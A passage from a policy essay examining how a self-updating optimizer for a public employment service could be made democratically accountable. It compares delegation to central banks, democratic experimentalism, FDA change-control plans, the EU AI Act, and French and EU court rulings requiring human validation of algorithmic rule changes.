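| Public preferences are fairly stable and the social cost is large | Mostly | The cost is large, but parties disagree about what the service is for |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their commitments | Yes | Only for lasting promises, such as subsidies |
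| The instruments work, and outside experts can assess them | Mostly | Partly: effects are slow, and the agency holds the data |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution or values | Disputed | No, unless parliament sets the priorities |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and the overall arrangement | Yes, through committees | Yes for yearly results, hardly for each version |
| Public esteem gives officials a reason to stick to the goal | Yes | Possibly for the board |

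The last condition matters in Tucker's account because central bankers care about their standing with other economists and the public, and a governor who lets inflation run high loses it. The optimizer has no standing to lose. Its board would, but few people become known for running an employment service well, and the board could blame a bad year on the software or its supplier.

The employment service fails most clearly on distribution. Tucker would leave distributional choices to elected politicians, who could still use the optimizer inside a ministry that answers to them. This arrangement is much more modest than an independent central bank, and it suits the service better.

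Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, was more willing to extend the model. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) he gave three reasons for leaving interest rates to the Fed: the subject is technical, the effects take a long time to appear, and fighting inflation hurts at once but brings benefits later. He noted that other policies share these features and suggested handling taxation in a similar way. Congress would settle the broad principles, including how much to raise and from whom, and an independent body would write the detailed tax code. He wanted politicians to keep the decisions that depend mainly on values.

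Employment policy meets all three of Blinder's tests to some degree. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber 2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people and found that the average effect on employment was close to zero in the short run and more positive two to three years after people finished. Blinder would delegate such a policy to keep it from people with short horizons, but an optimizer that scores a course by a survey six months later has a shorter horizon than most governments. A board could lengthen it by waiting for two-year results, but then the service would learn slowly and the weekly updates would be much less useful.

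### How Canada's central bank answers for its decisions

Delegation is democratic only if somebody can judge how the delegate has done. The Bank of Canada chooses its interest rate independently, but its target comes from an agreement with the federal government that the two review every five years. They renewed it on 5 November 2026. According to the Bank's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework*, the new agreement runs from January 2027 to December 2031 and keeps the target at 2% inflation, the midpoint of a 1% to 3% range.

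The Bank of Canada (2026) and the government agreed in a joint statement that monetary policy must promote Canadians' economic and financial well-being, and that it can best do so by keeping inflation low, stable and predictable. The bank sets interest rates to meet this narrower target, which it can influence and anyone can check, rather than in response to surveys of how satisfied people are. Parliament could likewise give the employment service a narrower target, such as raising the share of clients in steady work after two years, on the theory that steady work makes people better off. The target would leave out some of what Parliament cares about, but the results would be easier to dispute in public.

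Hearings and published reasons allow oversight in the years between renewals. In May 2026, the Bank of Canada told the House of Commons finance committee (2026) that it would overlook the immediate effect of the war in the Middle East on prices, but would not let high energy prices turn into lasting inflation. Inflation reached 3.1% in September. On 28 October the bank raised its rate by a quarter of a point to 2.5%, its first increase in more than three years, according to The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026). Thirteen days later the bank published a summary of the discussion behind the decision. A committee member can compare what the bank said in May with what it did in October and ask whether it acted too late.

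Results need interpretation even when the target is a single number. In October the bank forecast that inflation would stay around 3% through much of 2027 and return close to 2% only by the middle of 2028. That would not break the agreement. The Bank of Canada's *Canada's monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* (2026) explains that the agreement allows some flexibility over how quickly inflation comes back. Parliamentarians therefore have to judge whether the bank is dealing sensibly with an outside shock or making excuses. The board of the employment service would offer similar explanations in a recession, and with better reason, since unemployed people's satisfaction depends on much that the service cannot control.

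It is less clear how far the renewal lets elected politicians reconsider the goal. The bank spent several years on research and consulted the public, but both mostly concerned how to pursue the target: how to respond to supply shocks, measure underlying inflation and interpret housing costs. In February 2025, at the start of the review, its governor, Tiff Macklem, said this was not the time to question the 2% target. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that it was the first time since 1995 that the bank had ruled out a rethink. The government could still have insisted on one, but it agreed to the same number. The two sides announced the renewal minutes after the finance minister's budget, when few voters were likely to be thinking about inflation targets.

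Macklem had a serious argument. An inflation target works partly because people expect it to last, and a government that reopened it every five years would weaken those expectations. But commitment then conflicts with democratic review, and the Canadian process favours commitment. Renewal in Canada is also a weaker check than a sunset clause (a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it), because Parliament does not vote on the agreement. The case for a fixed goal is weaker for the employment service, because only employers and colleges with long commitments have plans that depend on parliament giving life satisfaction the same weight in 2031 as in 2027.

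The wording around the Canadian target does change. In the previous agreement, the Bank of Canada (2021) and the government also acknowledged a joint responsibility for promoting maximum sustainable employment. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to overrule the bank by issuing a specific, public written directive, though no government has done so. The employment service could easily adopt a similar rule. If a minister could change the objective's weights only through a signed and published order, nobody inside the agency could change them quietly.

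### Where the comparison with central banks is weakest

Almost no party campaigns for high inflation, but parties do campaign for different kinds of employment service. Some voters want it to get people into any job quickly, and others want it to help them find a good one. Supporters of delegation can reply that legislatures settle contested goals by voting and can delegate without full agreement. Congress, for instance, tells the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices without saying how to trade them off. The Fed's committee can work with this mandate because its members weigh the two goals at each meeting, but an optimizer cannot start until somebody enters the weights. If the law only mentions "earnings and well-being", an analyst will have to choose the weights, say 0.75 and 0.25, and so make the decision that parliament avoided.

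Small differences in those weights can change who gets help. Suppose the service can afford either coaching for 1,000 people who recently lost their jobs, which would raise each one's life satisfaction by 0.6 points, or a longer programme for 400 people who have been out of work for years, which would raise each one's by 1.2. Coaching produces 600 points in total and the longer programme 480, so an optimizer that maximizes the average chooses coaching. If parliament multiplies gains to the long-term unemployed by 1.3, the longer programme's total rises to 624 and the optimizer chooses it instead. A legislator might vote for 1.2 as a compromise without realizing that the total would then reach only 576, so the optimizer would still choose coaching and those 400 people would get nothing.

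Central banks redistribute too, since a higher interest rate hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings. Their defenders answer that everyone faces the same policy rate and that governments can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. This defence does not work for an employment service, which treats individuals differently and is itself one of the programmes through which governments compensate people. The tax-audit models described earlier also treated individuals differently, and they moved audits between rich and poor taxpayers when researchers changed the objective. The best reply is that the agency could simulate several sets of weights before the vote and publish who would gain and lose under each. Legislators would then know more about the effects of their choice than they do when they pass most welfare laws, at least until the labour market changed and the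 simulation went out of date.

A deeper objection is that people often cannot state their goals before they see the means. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom argued that officials and politicians find out what they value by choosing between actual policies, each of which offers a different mixture of values, rather than by ranking their values first and then looking for policies to match. For example, an optimizer set to raise clients' life satisfaction might have caseworkers stop urging them to apply for demanding jobs, because clients feel better without the pressure. Most legislators would object, though none of them had thought to forbid it beforehand.

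Monetary policy has less of this problem in ordinary times because its main instrument is a single interest rate. When central banks began buying government bonds on a huge scale after 2008, their methods became controversial too. Parliament can prohibit each unwelcome method the optimizer discovers, but only after someone notices it, and by then the optimizer will have applied it to several thousand people. Parliament can still delegate, but it has to examine the optimizer's methods as well as its results, which is the work delegation was supposed to spare it.

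The remaining difference is that a central bank's committee explains each decision, whereas an optimizer produces a log of changes and an estimate of their benefit. The committee's explanations also commit it to something, as the Bank of Canada's statement in May did. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2019) argue that an agency using an algorithm can still meet the American legal requirement to justify its policies. It can do so, in their view, by explaining what the algorithm maximizes, what data it uses and how staff tested it, without accounting for every internal calculation.

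That would justify running the optimizer, but it would not explain to a committee why version 113 moved 300 people from courses to subsidies. "Expected satisfaction was higher" is true of every version, so it doesn't explain any particular one. A language model could write a more detailed explanation of each update, but even a fluent explanation may not describe what caused the change. The board could investigate large shifts and give its own reasons for them, as a central bank does. It could probably manage that eight times a year but could not do it properly 52 times, so either the board would explain only a few of the updates or the optimizer would have to update less often.

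### What US law allows

American courts would probably let an agency use an optimizer, but Congress could not easily make the agency independent.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, examined whether the US Constitution lets agencies delegate decisions to machine-learning algorithms, and concluded that responsible use under human supervision can fit within existing law. Congress may delegate rule-making power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide how that power is used. Coglianese and Lehr argue that algorithms can easily meet this test because someone has to state the objective mathematically, which makes it far more precise than many statutes. Courts are warier of delegation to private parties, who may use public power for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no business interests. When courts apply the right to a fair procedure, they weigh what a person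 stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost of further safeguards, and an accurate algorithm might do well on that test.

The argument from precision has a gap, because the principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot fix an unlawfully vague statute by adopting its own limits. Precise weights chosen by analysts therefore do not make the statute more precise. This may not matter in practice, because the Court has accepted very broad principles for decades and would almost certainly accept an instruction to help unemployed people according to need.

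A newer case supports Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion with different reasoning. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a programme that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A private company projects the programme's costs every quarter, and its projections stand if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does not act within 14 days. The majority held that the FCC remained in control because it could reject or revise the company's figures. An agency with the same power over an optimizer's updates could make a similar argument, although the power would give it little control if its staff had no time to use it.

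Independence is harder to secure. For 90 years, Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) to stop presidents from dismissing the heads of some agencies without a cause such as neglect of duty. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let the President keep two such officials out of office while they challenged their dismissals. It rejected the idea that the same reasoning applied to the Federal Reserve, which it called "uniquely structured". Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote in dissent that the Fed's independence rests on the same constitutional foundations as that of the other agencies.

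On 29 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and they overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Their reasoning contradicts the theory of democracy behind delegation. Tucker wants an independent agency to answer to the legislature for a goal the legislature has set, but the majority held that officials who exercise executive power are accountable to the people only through an elected President who can remove them.

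In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the Federal Reserve as an exception. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The majority upheld the law protecting governors from dismissal without cause and ruled that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to respond. Chief Justice John Roberts drew on the history of the early national banks. Congress had printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that it had to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to someone else. Kydland and Prescott made essentially the same argument two centuries later.

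Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far and suggests that other agencies may need a founding-era precedent to join it. Even the Fed's protection is unsettled in practice, because the Court did not decide whether the President has cause to dismiss Cook. The White House has set up a committee of three administration officials to consider the question. Cook refused to attend a hearing planned for December, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), and her lawyer called the process a façade for a decision already made.

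An American employment service has no predecessor from the 1790s, and a board that decides who receives public help would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress could still write the objective and its weights into a statute, and people could sue if the board ignored them. But Congress could not stop a President who wanted better-looking unemployment figures before an election from replacing board members who refused to adjust the optimizer to produce them.

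## The view that constant revision can itself be democratic

Democratic experimentalists doubt that parliament can set the objective before the optimizer starts running, as supporters of delegation want it to. They argue, as Lindblom did, that people find out what they want from a policy partly by living under it. They would have officials and the people affected revise policies continually, including the goals. They consider frequent change compatible with democracy as long as those people take part and everyone has to give reasons. A policy optimizer revises its rules more often than any legislature could, but nobody has to give reasons for its updates.

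### Policy as a working hypothesis

The idea comes from American pragmatism, a school of philosophy that judges ideas by what happens when people act on them. In *The Public and Its Problems*, John Dewey (1927) argued that governments should treat policies as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed", observe their consequences closely, and revise them readily in response. Taken alone, this advice fairly describes the employment service's weekly loop.

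But Dewey also argued against government by experts. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. He therefore wanted experts to find and publish facts, and the public to judge what those facts meant for its common concerns. He defended voting on similar grounds. Anyone who needs a majority has to consult, argue and compromise, and in the process people bring up troubles that officials missed.

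Seventy years later, in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) designed institutions to put this into practice. They thought the central agencies the United States had built since the 1930s could not keep adjusting national rules to varied and changing local conditions. One of their examples was job training, which succeeds only if it suits the local labour market and fits with childcare and other family services. Somebody therefore has to adjust the training and the services together.

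In this scheme, a local council of officials sets provisional goals, chooses organizations to provide the services and reviews the results after a fixed period. The providers work out the details with the people who use the services. Each council also compares its results with those of councils facing similar problems, and one that does badly has to explain why another does better. Each council then revises its goals as well as its methods. Courts check that agencies have gathered and shared what the councils learned.

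Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) reduced this to a cycle that also fits international bodies. Central and local units, with interested outside groups, set provisional goals and ways to measure progress. Local units pursue the goals in their own way. In return for this freedom, they report regularly and submit their results for review by peers who have tried other methods. The participants then revise the goals, measures and procedures, and start again.

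Peer review cannot replace an election, because peers may share the same blind spots and voters cannot dismiss them. A version of the cycle in *Global Experimentalist Governance and Human Rights*, published by the European Society of International Law, calls for the active participation of the people affected. That helps, but participants are not an electorate either. Dorf and Sabel keep elections. Their councils answer to elected officials, and rival candidates can use the comparisons between districts to attack or defend a council's record. This is a good answer for a city or a national employment service, but a weaker one for international bodies, which usually have no common electorate.

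### Police beats in Chicago

One of Dorf and Sabel's main examples is the Chicago Alternative Policing Strategy. The police department tried it in five of its 25 districts in 1993 and extended it to the whole city in 1994. The department assigned a team of seven or eight officers to each of 279 neighbourhood beats for long periods and had them meet residents every month. Five or six officers and five to 30 residents usually came. They picked a pressing problem, agreed on a response and divided up the work. If people were selling crack from an apartment building, one group might investigate the landlord, another might ask the neighbours for evidence, and a third might get the city to repair the street lights.

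The meetings changed what the police were trying to do. Big-city departments had spent years getting to emergency calls faster, partly because calls were an indisputable sign of disorder. Response times fell, but arriving sooner did little to remove the causes of crime. Software designed to minimize response times would have kept reducing them, which was the wrong goal.

In 1995 about 5,000 residents attended each month, or roughly 18 per beat. Turnout was highest in the neighbourhoods with the most crime, although poor people usually participate in politics less than rich people. One survey found that officers and residents were working on 64% of the problems raised and had fully or partly solved about 60%.

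These figures suggest that people in poor districts will come to meetings that get things done. They do not show that the meetings reduced crime, and 5,000 people is a tiny share of a city of nearly three million. Chicago had also built only half of the scheme. Headquarters at first left the beats to manage alone. When many floundered, it ordered them to document their problems and results, but it still had no system for comparing beats when Dorf and Sabel wrote. The political scientist Wesley Skogan, who led the long-running evaluation, reported uneven results in *Police and Community in Chicago* (2006). Conditions improved most in Black neighbourhoods, while Latino residents, especially those who spoke mainly Spanish, took little part and saw little benefit.

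### What an optimizer can and cannot revise

Suppose the employment service has 20 regional offices. An optimizer could provide the comparisons that Chicago lacked by showing each office, every week, how its clients are doing relative to similar clients elsewhere.

The optimizer would be much worse at finding out why a method fails. Suppose parents of young children report low life satisfaction after starting a training course. The optimizer would learn that courses suit parents badly and give them a monthly check-in instead, which might well raise the average. At a meeting, the parents would explain that the class begins at 8:30, when they are taking their children to school, and the college could move it to 9:30. The optimizer can only choose among four kinds of help, using a score from 0 to 10, so it could find the best of the four without discovering the later class, which would have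 been better than any of them. Dorf and Sabel make a similar point about buses. Punctual, frequent service is little use if it doesn't run when people travel, and riders know those hours better than the operator.

The service could add an open question to its survey and have a language model summarize the answers, which would probably reveal the problem with the timetable. This would be cheap and worth doing. But someone would still have to negotiate with the college, and clients would have no chance to reply if the college said 9:30 was impossible.

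The gap between automatic updating and democratic revision is wider for goals. *Adaptive maximization of social welfare* (2023) considers a policymaker who repeatedly adjusts a tax rate or a level of unemployment benefit. The policymaker can see how people behave but not how well off they are, so the researchers combine machine learning with economic theory about welfare. Software told only to raise employment might cut benefits until people took any job at all, and including welfare in the objective guards against this. Still, someone has to define welfare at the start. Sabel and Zeitlin, in *Experimentalist governance*, expect people to discover their goals while solving problems. Clients might conclude after a year that the service should give more weight to whether jobs last, or whether caseworkers treat people with respect, but the software's weekly updates would not add either goal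 to its objective.

An optimizer could therefore be a tool within the experimentalists' cycle, adjusting the means every week while people meet at longer intervals to reconsider the goals. However, the experience of regulators gives reason to doubt that a government would hold those meetings.

### How rarely regulators plan to learn

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that revise their rules as knowledge improves. They defined planned adaptation as a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch, combined with a systematic effort to gather new evidence for doing so. Their best example is the set of standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) maintains for six common air pollutants. Congress required the EPA to review these standards every five years, beginning in 1980. EPA staff summarize the research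 on a pollutant's effects, outside scientists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to change the standard.

The reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as the limits it set. Under its early standard, the agency measured airborne particles of nearly every size. Studies then linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added limits for those under 2.5. The goal of reducing total particles would not have led an optimizer to make this change. Congress also funded ten years of research for the coming reviews. Even so, the EPA repeatedly missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to.

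McCray and colleagues assembled 32 federal initiatives that supposedly revised existing rules, and only five met their definition of planned adaptation: the air standards, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for humans and for animals. Six others were supposed to include regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, while others studied their rules but left them as they were. The search was informal, but it began with programmes that already had some reputation for revising rules, so planned adaptation is probably rarer than five in 32 across regulation as a whole.

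Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener also found a gap between law and practice. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), they report that at least 40 US statutes call for repeated reviews, but agencies carry them out inconsistently. Agencies are more likely to do so when a statute requires reviews at a specific interval, such as every five years, than when it says "periodically". Legislators rarely explain in the statute why they chose the interval. Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly, and less frequent where reviews are more expensive or the resulting instability does more harm to the people affected. A team that updates its service weekly because of a default setting has not weighed these factors either.

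Agencies have several reasons to leave old rules alone. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Frequent changes can also make an agency look weak, and people may resent complying with a rule that it might soon relax. None of the agencies had enthusiastically promoted re-examining old rules. In the main cases, Congress or another outside body had imposed it.

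An optimizer can refit a model with little staff time, but it also removes a safeguard. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked somewhat separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. The board that investigates air crashes, for instance, is separate from the agency that certifies aircraft. An optimizer assesses the evidence and changes the rule in one step. The employment service could restore some of the separation by having the national statistics office run the client survey.

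Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, distinguish planned adaptation, in which the regulator has to act each time, from intrinsic adaptation, in which the rule adjusts without the regulator. Their example of an intrinsic rule comes from a carbon market run by several north-eastern US states, which releases more permits from a reserve when the permit price reaches a set level. Intrinsic rules are faster but allow a narrower range of changes, and they suit cases where regulators know enough to set the thresholds in advance. Anyone can work out from the carbon reserve's rule what will happen at a given price. A policy optimizer is also intrinsic, but it is much harder to predict, and nobody can say in January which clients the employment service will send on courses in June.

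### Plans for changing medical devices

A pre-authorized change plan makes this uncertainty more manageable by specifying which updates may be made without new approval and how they must be tested. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 against basing administrative decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules, but American medical device regulators have been more permissive.

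The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies can sell them, and a company that significantly changes a device normally needs another review. This requirement is poorly suited to software that improves as its maker collects data. In February 2020 the FDA authorized software that guides users through an ultrasound scan of the heart, together with its maker's plan for future changes. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's current advice for devices that use AI.

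A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the company intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and introduce each one, including what data it will use and what result counts as a pass. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and combined. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the FDA wants a limited number of specifically described modifications, so a company cannot ask for general permission to improve its product.

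Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that companies generally still need a new submission for significant changes outside the plan, changes they did not test as promised, and changes to the plan itself. The device must also keep its intended use. In an example the FDA published in 2019, hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. With a suitable plan, the maker could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. If the new version could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new review before offering it for that purpose.

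These plans are the closest working model for an optimizer, but they resemble delegation more than democratic experimentalism. The FDA and the company agree on the plan, and patients have no formal part in revising it. That arrangement is easier to accept for an alarm, because nearly everyone agrees on what an alarm should do, and improving it for some patients takes nothing from others. The employment service has a fixed budget, so an update that gives one client a course can leave another with only a phone call.

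### The European rule on "substantial modification"

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies a similar idea to public services. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. This would probably include the employment service's optimizer. Before anyone uses such a system, the provider, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and must do so again after a "substantial modification".

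For a system that keeps learning in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider also has to document how the system will continue to comply with the Act as it changes. A weekly refit could easily qualify, but an unforeseen change of objective would probably require a new assessment.

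The European rule is weaker than the American one in that, for most high-risk uses in public services, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An agency that built its own optimizer could therefore both draw up the list of permitted changes and approve it. Public authorities can demand the documents and act against a system that breaks the rules, but usually only after it is in use.

Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

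### A change plan for the employment service

A plan for the employment service might look like this:

| Change | Rule under the plan |
|---|---|
| Refitting the model on newer data | Allowed weekly, if the new version predicts at least as well as the old one, overall and for each main group of clients |
| Moving the risk threshold for coaching | Allowed weekly, between 55% and 65% |
| Moving money between kinds of help | Allowed twice a year, up to 3 percentage points from the shares parliament approved, on evidence from randomly assigned clients |
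| Assigning clients at random | Allowed for up to 5% of new clients |
| Adding a data source or a kind of help, or changing the objective | New approval |
| Changing the terms for people already on a course or subsidy | Forbidden |

The limit on moving money applies to the change from the shares parliament approved, rather than from last month's shares, because small permitted changes can add up. If a new version fails its test, the service keeps the old one. Parliament or an independent regulator would have to approve the plan, so that the ministry could not authorize its own changes.

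Requiring good evidence would slow the optimizer considerably. Randomly assigning 5% of the 5,000 clients gives 250 people a week, or about 62 for each kind of help. On the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for all 5,000, one week would give a margin of error of about 0.7 points for the difference between two kinds, which is too wide to detect most real benefits. After 26 weeks the margin would fall to about 0.14 points. The optimizer could learn faster from its other clients, but comparisons between them are less trustworthy because it chose their help based on their circumstances. A service that took testing as seriously as the FDA does would still refit its model weekly but would move money only about twice a year.

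The plan would also mean experimenting on 250 unemployed people every week. Dorf and Sabel want to make it hard to block an experiment in advance just by imagining harms, and easy to demand improvements once another place does better. This approach is reasonable when a neighbourhood tries its own idea for dealing with a crack house, but harder to justify when software assigns someone to a monthly check-in partly to see what happens, because that person had no part in designing the experiment and may badly need a job.

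Asking for consent would not entirely solve the problem. Some people would agree because they feared that refusing would count against them, and those who refused might differ from those who agreed, which would bias the results. Finland instead passed a law for its experiment, which paid an unconditional €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 to 2,000 randomly chosen people who had been receiving unemployment benefits. They could not decline to take part, but parliament had debated the law, and participants kept the money if they found work. The employment service should have a similar law, and it should choose at random only among kinds of help that a caseworker considers suitable. It could also let people leave the random group without giving a reason. If one in ten left, 225 would remain each week and the results would be almost as precise.

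The plan so far covers only means. To satisfy experimentalists, the service would also need a way to revise its goals. Each of the 20 regions could have a council of clients, caseworkers, employers and colleges that met every six months, compared its region's results with those of other regions and proposed changes to the objective. Parliament would have to vote on any proposal that several councils supported.

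Clients would probably be the weakest members. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may avoid repeated reviews because they expect companies to have the advantage in them. An employers' association can send the same lawyer to every meeting, whereas clients leave the service when they find work. Many of the clients harmed by a bad version in spring would therefore have left by autumn.

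Dorf and Sabel divide this worry into two claims, that poor people lack bargaining power and that hardship leaves them unable to take part at all. They answer the second claim well. English peasants won better terms after the Black Death, many enslaved Americans left the plantations as soon as the Civil War gave them the chance, and residents of poor Chicago neighbourhoods ran their meetings as successfully as residents of rich ones did. Their answer on bargaining power is less convincing. They argue that part of the elite may ally with the poor, and that in confusing times nobody knows exactly where their interests lie. Both happen, but clients could hardly rely on either at a routine meeting about wage subsidies.

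Participation can weaken critics. When several US states reformed their family services, groups that might have blocked the changes had to offer their own proposals, and their later criticism carried less weight because they had helped to shape the result. Dorf and Sabel consider this an advantage because it prevents obstruction. But a single client on a council with ten professionals could appear to endorse a decision she had no real chance of changing. The service could reduce this risk by paying clients to attend, choosing them by lot from current and former users, giving them their own analyst and letting them send objections directly to parliament.

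## The view that no rule should change without human approval

Under the change plan for the employment service, the optimizer could refit its model every week without anyone's approval. On the strictest view of democratic oversight, the software may learn from its results and propose a new version, but it may not apply that version to anyone until a person or institution with authority over the rule has approved it. People who hold this view accept that some clients will do worse while a better version awaits approval. They think a government should use power over people only under rules that somebody has made and can answer for.

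### Fuller on laws that keep changing

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, a king who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Among other mistakes, he keeps his code secret, applies rules to past conduct and issues commands that nobody could obey. When he finally has a code his subjects can follow, he amends it so often that a pamphlet appears titled "A law that changes every day is worse than no law at all". Fuller used each failure to identify a condition that rules must meet to work as law. People can obey a rule, or plan around it, only if they can find out what it is before they act and can expect it to hold afterwards. He thought frequent changes did much the same harm as retroactive laws, because both upset plans that people made under the old rule.

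An optimizer makes it hard to meet two of these conditions, publication and constancy. The service can publish this week's rules but not next month's, because those depend on results it does not yet have. It could publish how the software chooses rules, but a client who read that would still not know what the future rules would be.

This matters most when people have to act on the rule. Suppose the service stops paying clients who miss too many appointments, and the optimizer moves the limit between two and four. A client who has already missed two needs to know the limit before she stays at home with a sick child. A client waiting to hear whether he will get coaching or a monthly check-in has much less to plan. Fuller's argument for constancy is therefore strong for duties and penalties, but weaker for the choice between services. He also thought constancy was the condition least suited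 to being made a constitutional rule, since governments sometimes have to change laws quickly.

Human approval does not by itself make rules constant. If an official approves a new version every Monday, the rules change as often as they would without approval. To satisfy Fuller, the service would also have to publish each version some weeks before using it and then keep it for a minimum period. Approval does ensure that someone with legal authority has decided what the rule is. *Evolving AI based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) makes a related argument about public administration in the European Union. It argues that agencies can use AI lawfully if legislation sets out in some detail what a system may do and each decision comes with detailed reasons, especially about the data behind it.

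### The French ruling

France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) can strike down a law before it takes effect. Its leading ruling on self-learning software, *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), concerned a data protection law that let agencies make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. A group of senators objected that self-learning algorithms might revise the rules they applied, so an agency would not know the rules behind its own decisions. They argued that the government would be abandoning its rule-making power to software. In an argument close to Fuller's, they added that nobody could determine such rules in advance, which would violate the principle that regulations must be public.

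The Council upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly. It held that an agency could use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria that the agency had defined in advance, so the government had not given up its rule-making power. An agency that decides by algorithm alone must say so in the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone. The person affected must be able to appeal to the agency, which must then decide again without relying only on the algorithm. A court can demand details of how the algorithm works. Decisions made by algorithm alone may not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, union membership and health, so the employment service could not, for example, let software alone choose a course for someone on the basis of a back injury.

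Paragraph 71 requires the agency to keep enough control of the algorithm and its changes to explain to each person, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules cannot be the sole basis of a decision about an individual unless the agency controls and validates the revisions.

This is much less than a ban on self-learning software. Agencies may use it if they validate the changes. Paragraph 71 does not apply when an official makes the final decision with the software's advice. Validation does not have to involve parliament or the public. But the Council required validation so that agencies could explain their decisions, and an official's signature should therefore not be enough if that official could not explain the new version.

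*Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2020) covers the Council's later ruling on the algorithms that universities use to sort applications. The Council did not make universities disclose the algorithms to everyone, but it required each one to publish, once admissions were over, how far it had used algorithms and which criteria it had applied. Applicants therefore learn the criteria too late to act on them. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) listed the 2018 ruling among its precedents on algorithms for a 2023 case about a Paris Olympics law, which let the authorities test software that watches video of crowds for events such as abandoned luggage. The Council upheld the test, partly because the law kept people in control of the software's development and any changes to it.

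### The European ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) was stricter in one respect in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which arose from a Belgian rights group's challenge to the screening of airline passengers. Under an EU directive, a unit in each member state compares booking records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. Such criteria might describe a passenger who buys a last-minute ticket in cash on a route popular with drug traffickers. Staff must check each match individually before passing it on. These checks matter because about five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, according to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the Court's judges.

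In paragraph 194 the Court held that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weighting, without human intervention or review. It added that people might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged a particular passenger. Checking the match would then be pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

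The reference to weighting matters because a refit often changes only the weights, not the list of criteria. If a court applied the same reasoning to the employment service, the optimizer could not make even its routine weekly refits without review. The European ruling, unlike the French one, also covers software that only advises, since staff already had to check every match.

The Court required the screening units to review the criteria regularly and update them in light of experience, to reduce the number of false matches. Units may therefore learn from their results, but people have to be involved in the changes. The Court did not require the units to publish the criteria. A passenger must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to sue, and a court must be able to examine the criteria, but the authorities may withhold them until then. Rules can thus be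 "pre-determined" in the Court's sense and still fail Fuller's test of publication.

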